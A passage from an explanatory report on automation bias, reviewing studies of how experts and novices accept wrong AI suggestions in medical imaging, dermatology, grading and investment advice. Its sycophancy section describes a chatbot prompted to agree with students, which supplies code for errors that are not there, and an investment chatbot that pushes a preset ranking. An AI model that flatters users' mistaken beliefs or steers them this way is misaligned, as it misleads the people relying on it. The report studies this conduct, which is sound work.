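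Experience protected readers most clearly in the small brain-scan experiment mentioned earlier, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. It compared three groups of three readers: residents with at most a year in neuroradiology, board-certified radiologists, and board-certified neuroradiologists with 4 to 14 years in that specialty. They read each scan with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. The software falsely marked some healthy vessels. Without it, each group was certain in 60% to 63% of readings that these vessels were healthy. The false marks reduced that share sharply among the residents and to 47% among the certified radiologists, but didn't change it among the neuroradiologists.

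The three groups were equally accurate on these vessels at the start, so the later differences can't be explained by some groups having more correct answers that could change to wrong ones. The false marks also led the residents to recommend more follow-up MRI scans: 21 with the software and 9 without it. The neuroradiologists recommended 6 with it and 8 without it. With only three people in each group, though, one unusually cautious or trusting reader could change the result considerably.

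### Autism diagnosis and investment advice

In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training, each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the software and two without. When the software was wrong, the trainees never made the right decision, while the trained clinicians did so 67% of the time.

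Those percentages represent 0 right answers in 4 decisions by the other clinicians and 4 in 6 by trained clinicians. If the four right answers were distributed at random among the ten decisions, there would be about a 7% chance that all four came from trained clinicians. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the suggestion, but there are too few decisions to support a firm conclusion.

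In one of the two cases with wrong suggestions, the software suggested that the child did not have autism, but the notes still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying that he did. Both trainees who saw the suggestion decided wrongly, while three of the four trainees who read the notes without the software decided correctly. This looks like automation bias, but the trained clinicians showed the reverse pattern. Two of the four who saw the wrong suggestion decided correctly, and neither of the two who worked without it did.

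In investment advice, several answers may be defensible. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three anonymised drug companies, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own. Afterwards, 47% of participants changed their ranking. On average, participants moved a little under half of the way from their first ranking to the chatbot's.

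An exploratory analysis by Rahman and colleagues suggested that the 152 beginner or intermediate investors in this experiment were more susceptible to the chatbot's advice than the 88 advanced or expert ones. Participants rated their own experience, and only 9 chose "expert". Because no suggestion was wrong, the experiment measured how much advice influenced investors, not whether they accepted errors. The assigned ranking was arbitrary, like the roll in the dice experiments, but the chatbot supported it with real market data, so an investor who moved toward it had not necessarily made a mistake.

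### The results side by side

The "comparison" column below gives accuracy without AI on the same cases, with two exceptions. For mammograms it gives accuracy with correct AI suggestions, and for autism it gives accuracy without AI across all eight cases. The brain-scan figures are the share of readings in which the reader was certain that a healthy vessel was healthy.

| Task and share of wrong suggestions | Group | Comparison | With wrong suggestion | Loss in points |
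|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 12 of 40 (simulated AI) | Inexperienced, 11 people | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| | Moderately experienced, 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| | Very experienced, 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Arm and hand X-rays, 9 of 21 (real AI) | Students, 54 | 59.0% | 49.4% | 9.6 |
| | Qualified radiographers, 40 | 68.6% | 64.3% | 4.3 |
| Eardrum photographs, 3 of 21 (simulated AI) | Medical students, 73 | 35% | 17% | 18 |
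| | Up to 5 years, 78 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| | 6 to 10 years, 74 | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| | 11 years or more, 34 | 56% | 36% | 20 |
| Brain scans, 10 of 20 (real AI) | Residents, 3 | 63% | 23% | 40 |
| | Certified radiologists, 3 | 60% | 47% | 13 |
| | Certified neuroradiologists, 3 | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| Autism referral, 2 of 8 (real AI) | Trainees, 10 | 65% | 0% | 65 |
| | Trained clinicians, 11 | 68% | 67% | 1 |
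| Ranking shares, no wrong suggestions (real AI) | Lower self-rated experience, 152 | No right answer | Moved more toward the AI | Not applicable |
| | Higher self-rated experience, 88 | No right answer | Moved less toward the AI | Not applicable |

In all five experiments whose questions had right answers, the most experienced group was right more often than the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong. In four of the five, its accuracy also fell by fewer points. The exception was the eardrum experiment, where the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by the most points because it started highest. They lost 36% of their starting accuracy, while the students lost 51% of theirs.

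Experience removed the loss completely only for the three neuroradiologists. It nearly did so for the trained clinicians in the autism study, but they made just six decisions with wrong suggestions. Similarly, in two experiments described earlier, radiology residents who had finished a breast imaging rotation performed steadily despite misleading output that badly affected their juniors, and pathologists with more years of practice moved less toward the AI system's estimates. The evidence therefore suggests that experience usually reduces the loss but seldom removes it.

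### Why the gaps differ

The share of wrong suggestions ranged from one in seven to one in two, but it doesn't explain the pattern. The two highest error rates were in the X-ray experiment, where students lost 10 points, and the brain-scan experiment, where residents lost 40. What people had seen of the system beforehand may matter more. The mammography experiment opened with ten right suggestions, and the brain-scan readers first saw five correct examples meant to build their trust. The radiographers had no such introduction, and their system was wrong almost as often as it was right. Their average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale during the experiment.

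How easily people could see the error probably mattered too. Without AI, participants in the eardrum experiment were right on 67% of the images that would later carry a right suggestion, but on only 41% of the three that would carry a wrong one. Students were right on 35% of those three, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three diagnoses, so they had little knowledge with which to contradict the AI. In the radiography experiment, participants without AI did better on the examinations that the system got wrong (62% right) than on those it got right (49%), so its mistakes tended to be ones that people could spot for themselves. This may be one reason why both groups of radiographers lost so little accuracy.

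Even if experience matters in general, experts and novices will differ little on errors that both can see or that neither can. The gap should be widest for errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise, such as the false marks on the brain scans. Most of these were harmless vascular loops or small natural widenings where a vessel branches off, which a neuroradiologist sees regularly and a first-year resident may not recognise.

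Those marks were also false alarms, which a reader can check by looking at the marked spot, whereas a missed finding leaves nothing to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were working screening readers, so experience evidently gave them limited protection against omissions. However, the study did not compare levels of experience, and its ten readers worked on a set of cases with unusually many errors.

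When researchers simulate the AI, they choose which cases get wrong suggestions and how wrong those suggestions are, so they partly determine the size of any gap they find. Testing a real system is more realistic because nobody selected its errors, but a small experiment may include only a few of them. The autism software was wrong on two cases, and one of those had the flawed notes. An organisation that wants to predict how its reviewers will perform should therefore look for an experiment whose errors resemble those of its own system, even if there is a larger experiment on another kind of error.

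### Using experience to choose reviewers

Researchers can't assign experience at random, so the experienced groups in these experiments may also have differed from the others in age, confidence, or whatever led them to stay in the specialty. The experiments therefore don't show that novices would become as resistant to wrong suggestions after more years on the job. This matters little if an organisation only wants to pick people who do well, but more if it hopes to turn novices into good reviewers.

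The people most at risk from wrong suggestions may also have the most to gain from right ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, makes this argument about junior doctors and recommends giving them AI only with training and supervision. The brain-scan experiment supports the argument well: the residents found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software, while the neuroradiologists had little room to improve. The other evidence supports it less. In the eardrum experiment, right suggestions raised accuracy by 14 points among the medical students and by 16 among the most experienced physicians, and the qualified radiographers gained slightly more than the students.

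Experience can also be a disadvantage. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right answer even though the AI's suggestion was also right. A selection test that used only wrong suggestions would miss such errors.

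Reviewers' errors on images where the AI was right can outweigh the benefit of catching its mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 eardrum images, and reviewers perform as they did in Hedman and colleagues' study. On the 50 images with wrong suggestions, the most experienced physicians would give 32 wrong answers and the students about 42. On the other 950, the physicians would give about 124 wrong answers and the students about 162. Choosing the physicians over the students would prevent nearly 50 errors, about 38 of them on images where the suggestion was right. Someone who approved every suggestion would make 50 errors, far fewer than either group.

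These totals are only an illustration, because real reviewers might defer more to a system they knew to be 95% accurate than these participants did to an unfamiliar one. But they show why an organisation choosing reviewers needs to know its own system's error rate. The rarer the system's mistakes, the more a reviewer's value depends on leaving right suggestions alone, and years of experience are a poor predictor of who will do that.

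## Why novices accept wrong suggestions

To reject a wrong suggestion, a reviewer needs a conflicting answer of her own or a way to check the suggestion, such as looking at the place on a scan where software has marked an aneurysm. Novices often have neither. In the eardrum experiment, for example, most of the medical students did not have the right answer when they received a wrong suggestion.

An expert who examines a rash usually has a likely diagnosis in mind before she reads the AI's suggestion. If the two conflict, she can go back to the rash and look for features that fit only one of them. A novice has no diagnosis in mind, so the suggestion becomes his first hypothesis. He then looks for features that fit it and will probably find some, because many skin conditions look alike. He may look as carefully as the expert does, but he hasn't checked whether another diagnosis fits better.

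Orson Xu, who led the skin-disease study described below, gives a similar account, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. He says clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have, while non-experts may use its explanation to form their opinion. This is an interpretation, since his experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them.

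### When deferring pays

Accepting the suggestion can also be a novice's best bet. Take a yes-or-no question that the AI system answers correctly with probability a and the reviewer, working alone, with probability h. Assume that their errors are unrelated, which is often untrue in practice. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the AI is right and the reviewer wrong is a(1 − h), and the probability of the reverse is h(1 − a). After a disagreement, therefore:

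probability that the AI is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The result is above one half whenever a is greater than h, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about the case should side with whichever of the two is more accurate overall. The table gives three worked examples, with counts per 1,000 cases.

| AI accuracy (a) | Reviewer's accuracy alone (h) | Disagreements | AI right | Reviewer right | Chance that the AI is right |
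|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 420 | 360 | 60 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 140 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 68 | 49 | 19 | 0.72 |

The reviewer in the top row is a novice. If he always defers to the system, he gets 900 cases right instead of 600, so deferring is reasonable. But he then catches none of the system's 100 errors, including the 60 he would have avoided alone, and the organisation gets the same answers it would have had without a reviewer.

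The expert in the middle row should trust her own answer, which gives her 950 right answers instead of 900. In the bottom row she is just as skilled, but the system's accuracy has improved to 98%. If she still overrides it whenever they disagree, she will correct 19 errors and introduce 49. To correct the 19 errors without introducing the 49, she needs a reason specific to the case before she overrides the system.

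Well-founded confidence in a particular answer can give her reason to reject the AI's suggestion. Her 95% accuracy is an average over easy and hard cases. If she recognises a certain condition correctly 99 times in 100, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree about it falls to 0.33. She may also know that the system does badly on a certain kind of case, so its 98% accuracy doesn't apply there.

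A check can do the same for a novice. Suppose the novice in the top row has a simple test that 80% of wrong suggestions fail, but only 10% of right ones. In his 420 disagreements with the system, 48 of the 60 wrong suggestions fail the test, and so do 36 of the 360 right ones. A suggestion that fails is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, so he should reject it. He now catches 48 of the system's 100 errors, but he also rejects 36 right suggestions, so his score rises only from 900 to 912. An organisation that looked only at his score would hardly notice that he had started to catch errors.

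### The skin-disease study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI explanations affect people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first read a short tutorial on warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI system was right on 10 of them.

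The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of AI help. One group saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Each of the other groups also saw either a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unaided answers.

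| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. This pattern is consistent with explanations making people follow the AI more often without helping them tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, written explanations appeared to lower accuracy more than bare predictions did, but the evidence for this is not strong (p = 0.035), and each participant saw only two wrong predictions.

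Even so, the people with written explanations had the largest overall gain. Compared with a bare prediction, the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, explanations raise total accuracy as long as the system is right more than about 58% of the time, and this one was right 83% of the time. Lay people were 69.7% accurate alone, so by the formula above the AI would have been right in about 68% of disagreements. The four groups combined reached 75.8% with AI, less than the 83.3% they would have scored by accepting every AI suggestion.

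In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice did a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood. The AI system was right on about 79% of the images. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their training and resisted the errors.

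The physicians' low starting accuracy makes it hard to judge whether they resisted the wrong suggestions. A physician who gets about one image in nine right has few right answers to lose, so wrong suggestions can't lower the score by much, even if the physician accepts every one. A catch rate would show whether they resisted. The physicians were experts by credential, but they scored low when tested on naming these diseases from a photograph.

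The physicians seem to have treated the AI's suggestion as one candidate among several. The share of images with the right diagnosis anywhere among their three answers rose by 43.5 points, twice as much as the share with the right diagnosis first. They may often have added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it at the top. This approach would fit Xu's view that experts weigh a suggestion against other possibilities, but it also left many first answers wrong on images where the AI was right.

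Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the lay and physician results are not directly comparable because the two groups did different tasks, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if the participant got none of the images right that the AI got wrong. They estimated that deferential participants were about 7 percentage points more common among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13 points). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, says that resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience, but such a small difference between two groups can't support that claim.

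The researchers also found that the weakest performers deferred most. Deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time when working alone, compared with 72.5% for other lay people, and the gap among physicians was larger. But this result is partly guaranteed by the definition of "deferential", which includes anyone who got both of the relevant images wrong. A lay person who is right 65.8% of the time and ignores the AI still has about a 12% chance of doing that. For a physician who is right 11.5% of the time, the chance is about 78%. The label therefore covers both people who followed the AI and people who could not do the task. The finding is still believable, because people who do badly alone have the most to gain from deferring.

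### How an explanation can mislead a novice

In the skin-disease study, a system separate from GPT-4V made the diagnosis. The researchers then told GPT-4V the result and asked it to list the reasons for it in short bullet points. They used the same instructions whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so the presence of reasons was no evidence that it was correct. A reader could judge that only from the quality of the reasons, which takes knowledge of skin disease.

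In one example shown to participants, the AI system classified a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking mole that is not melanoma, as melanoma. Its written explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person could check this against the photograph and would probably agree, and the tutorial had taught that asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma. But a lay person would probably not know that harmless moles of this type can also be asymmetrical. The check therefore seemed to confirm the wrong answer, although it could not separate the two diagnoses.

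According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely described signs that weren't there and more often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Fact-checking each statement would therefore have caught few of the misleading explanations.

Vague explanations did not put lay people off either. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers classed an explanation as low quality if it averaged below 3 out of 5 on either scale. When the AI was right but the explanation was low quality, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. Zewe reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, but the published comparison shows only that poor text persuaded people more than poor pictures, not that it persuaded them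 more than good text. The dermatologists also agreed only moderately in their ratings.

Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it takes so little effort to understand. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images, whereas a written explanation already connects what is visible to a conclusion. When the AI was wrong, lay people who read written explanations were also worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy, so a manager could not have relied on them to ask for help on the cases they were getting wrong.

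Explanations can also mislead for technical reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that most are approximations computed after the prediction and do not reproduce how the model reached it. A small change to the image can alter them, and the paper adds that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A reviewer who finds an explanation sensible may therefore not have checked the reasoning behind the answer.

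In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots look like competent reasoners when they display their reasoning step by step, and that people defer to them when they also believe the chatbot knows more than they do. They borrow a philosophical account of authority in which an expert's verdict replaces one's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. A novice who defers in this way will disregard a sign in the case that contradicts the suggestion, even if he notices it.

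Lack and colleagues contrast chatbots with household machines. If a washing machine always underestimates its finishing time, its owner soon learns to discount the estimate because she sees when the cycle ends. People who ask a chatbot a question often never find out whether the answer was right. The same is true of many reviewers, and a novice with no answer of his own is even less likely to discover the system's faults.

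Their paper, which contains no experiment, concludes that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. The results for lay people in the skin-disease study support the worry behind this advice but also suggest a drawback to following it. Without written explanations, participants would probably have given up fewer right answers when the AI was wrong, but made more mistakes overall. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch errors might accept that trade-off, but a patient deciding whether to see a doctor about a mole might not, at least if the system is accurate.

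Explanations seem more useful to people who can judge them, though the evidence is modest. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) when the AI explained its predictions and 79.9% when it did not. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the primary care physicians in the skin-disease study, written explanations produced the smallest gain of the four kinds of help, 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for a prediction alone, though chance could account for that difference.

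Xu and colleagues recommend showing lay people similar images instead of written reasons, because comparing images requires active effort. Their results give this limited support: when the AI was wrong, similar images did less harm than text but slightly more than a prediction with no explanation. This may be because every image came from the diagnosis the AI had chosen. Examples of the rival diagnosis might give novices a more useful comparison, but the experiment did not test them.

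### When the assistant repeats the novice's mistake

A wrong suggestion can also come from the user, if a chatbot agrees with a mistaken idea and helps to carry it out. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on 24 undergraduates who said they knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. The students tried to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data.

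Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to support the user's beliefs, and on the other with a chatbot that had no such instruction. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. The instruction concerned agreement, not flattery. Before using either chatbot, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it, and the researchers encouraged them to start with their own ideas.

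The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in F1 score each student achieved. The F1 score combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement on average with the less agreeable chatbot. With the agreeable one they achieved 4.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied greatly between students, but the difference between the chatbots was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

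The students trusted the agreeable chatbot no more than the other one. They put mistaken ideas to both about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent, but the advice they received differed. When a student asked how to fix a problem that the program didn't have, the agreeable chatbot often supplied code for that problem. One student spent several exchanges trying to get irrelevant code to run and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

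Before and after each session with a chatbot, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. The less agreeable chatbot moved students towards the truth on points where they had been wrong, while the agreeable one made no significant difference. Neither had a clear advantage in how many statements students got right, so the effect was mainly on how confident they were in their beliefs.

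Most students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. In interviews, 7 of the 24 described a difference related to agreement, 5 mentioned something else, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They sensed that they had made less progress with the agreeable one and that it had offered fewer alternative ideas, but some blamed the way they had phrased their questions.

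Adapting the formula for disagreements shows why agreement from an assistant that repeats a novice's beliefs is so misleading. Suppose a novice answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and an independent system does so 90% of the time. Both are right on 54% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, their answer is correct about 93% of the time. If the assistant instead repeats whatever the novice believes, their shared answer is correct only 60% of the time. A novice who mistakes this repetition for independent agreement will be far too confident.

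This also limits the protection a reviewer gets from forming an answer before consulting the AI. The students had written down their own hypotheses, but then they shared them with the chatbot. A reviewer who wants an independent opinion should not tell the system her answer until it has given its own.

The difference between 49.3% and 4.8% probably overstates the effect of an ordinary chatbot. The researchers prompted one chatbot to agree, and they gave both a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another model had drawn up with access to the solutions. The less agreeable chatbot was therefore better able to correct students than most assistants are. The sessions were also short, and all the students came from one university.

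Correction doesn't always work either. One student told the less agreeable chatbot that their model couldn't be overfitting (learning the training data too closely) because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly explained that it was overfitting, but the student dismissed the advice, left the fault in place and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. People can reject a suggestion when they have their own answer, but a novice's answer may be wrong.

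## When qualified reviewers miss the error

Novices often accept a wrong suggestion because they have no answer of their own to compare it with. Qualified reviewers sometimes accept one even when they know enough to reject it. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which teachers had all the information they needed to correct a wrong mark, but on average corrected only about half of the error.

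### Teachers and the wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece, with about 20 years' experience on average, to re-mark a piece of student work in their own subject. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

The work contained five answers, and a list beside it showed which were right. Each teacher also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. This mark was always wrong. It was too harsh when the work had four right answers and deserved 8, as some teachers saw, and too lenient when it had one right answer and deserved 2, as the others saw.

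The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's final mark and the fair mark. The gap was 3 points if the teacher left the 5 unchanged and 0 if the teacher corrected it fully.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

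When the suggested mark was too harsh, the gap was 0.30 of a mark (22%) larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics. Without that adjustment, it was 0.20 of a mark (about 14%) larger. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small on a ten-point scale, and most of the gap was there under either label. Every group saw a suggested mark of 5, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap came from that suggestion and how much from the teachers' own standards.

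When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the study, says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whoever had made them. But both groups given lenient marks ended further from the fair mark than either group given harsh ones, perhaps because teachers dislike giving any student 2 out of 10. A school that checked only for harsh AI marks would therefore miss the larger errors.

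In the same article, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. After marking, the teachers rated the grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

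This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A teacher who has just let a mark stand may rate the grader highly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's even when the mark was harsh. If teachers defer to graders they consider able, they should have corrected the AI more than the colleague.

The AI label had the largest effects on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues advise caution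 about these comparisons because some intervals overlap. The median self-rating for technological literacy was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so some teachers in the lower group probably considered themselves quite capable.

Enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to explain the result. The teachers averaged slightly below zero on the same kind of scale when asked afterwards whether they would let AI grade students. Inattention doesn't explain it either, since it should have affected both labels equally.

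The experiment had no novice group, so it can't show whether teachers resist wrong marks better or worse than untrained people. It does show that an AI label can make qualified people less willing to correct a mistake, even when the right answer takes moments to work out. Teachers might defer to the AI more or less in real marking, where they have no list of right and wrong answers.

### Doctors trained to question AI

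Training people to evaluate AI output critically is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers.

The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional reference sources, or both. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the doctors and inserted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

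Doctors who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for practising doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

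If these averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the loss on the three with errors was about 28 points, twice the average loss. Under the same assumptions, doctors still gave the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors, so they were vulnerable to the errors but did not simply accept whatever they read.

Like the 2023 mammography experiment, the Pakistani trial did not test anyone without AI, so some of its doctors might have scored no better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. This makes it more likely that wrong AI advice also lowered the doctors' accuracy in the Pakistani trial.

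The 20-hour course may have helped, but every doctor in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial shows only that the course did not remove the problem when half the cases contained planted errors, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring, but it doesn't show what doctors would do with a wrong AI assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used in referrals to specialists. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, and the researchers concluded that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But if those assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway,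 the notes would look alike even if doctors had copied them.

### When the software does the searching

In both experiments, reviewers saw a wrong answer that they could reject. But when detection software leaves a cancer unmarked, there is no suggestion to reject, and an expert who lets the software guide her search may never look closely at where the cancer is.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) may describe a case of this. The paper re-analysed a study in which 50 readers examined 180 mammograms twice, once with marks from computer-aided detection software and once without. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average, and no sign that the software affected able and less able readers differently. The re-analysis found, as mentioned earlier, that the six most skilled readers did worse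 on difficult cancers when they used the software.

The re-analysis ranked readers by their skill without the software, measured as the share of cancers they recalled for further tests minus the share of normal cases they recalled. It ranked the 60 cancers by how many readers had missed them without the software. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones, or about two fewer cancers each.

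Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they divided the readers into groups after seeing the results. Some of the six readers also probably ranked high partly because they were lucky in the unaided round. Their scores would then tend to fall in another round, with or without the software, an effect called regression to the mean.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show that measuring radiologists' unaided skill and their improvement with AI on the same X-rays can be misleading. Less skilled radiologists appeared to gain much more when the researchers did this, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of X-rays and improvement on another.

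Povyakalo and colleagues considered regression to the mean and thought it had little influence, because readers' overall skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found. But with only 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is weak grounds for ruling out a connection. The loss among the most skilled readers may be real, but this analysis can't establish it.

Better evidence supports the more general claim that missing marks impair the search. In two supplementary studies by the same group, which used many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, radiologists found significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it. The trade publication Patient Care reports a similar pattern in another study of visible masses. Doctors found about 83% of the cancers that the software had marked, with or without its help. Of the cancers it had not marked, they found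 37.4% without the software and 30.1% with it.

Reduced effort is one likely cause. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave AI predictions too little weight overall, so reduced effort is a separate problem from trusting the AI too much. The experiment tested fact-checking, so it can only suggest what happens when a specialist reads a scan.

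### Whether experience predicts who gains

Yu and colleagues used data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. They measured the error in each estimate as its distance from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points, while others' rose by as much as 1.3.

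The researchers could not predict these differences from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or previous use of AI tools. Radiologists whose backgrounds suggested they would benefit more improved by 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.09 for those expected to benefit less. Unaided skill was no better a predictor. The accuracy of the AI mattered more. Its errors made radiologists' estimates worse across all conditions combined, and on half of the conditions individually.

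This result is compatible with the finding that experienced people usually handle wrong suggestions better, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall gain from AI, which includes the benefit of right suggestions. An experienced radiologist could catch more of the AI's errors but benefit less from its correct answers, and end up with the same gain as a junior colleague. The participants were all qualified radiologists, so the study provides little evidence about how they compare with novices.

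Later work has not settled which readers gain most from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, examined 13 studies with results for individual readers. In several, less experienced readers benefited more. In one study of 18 readers, AI helped those with under five years' experience find lung nodules about as often as those with ten years or more. However, many of the experience groups in these studies had only one reader.

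*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), can't count as evidence about experts. It claimed that an AI tool had greatly increased the output of the best materials scientists in a large company because they were skilled at discarding its bad suggestions. This appeared to be much stronger evidence in favour of experts, and people still cite the paper for it. But in May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and that it had asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

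### Cases outside the expert's knowledge

Reviewers qualified in a field may still know little about a particular case within it. The primary care physicians in the skin-disease study, for example, were qualified doctors but could seldom name the disease in a photograph.

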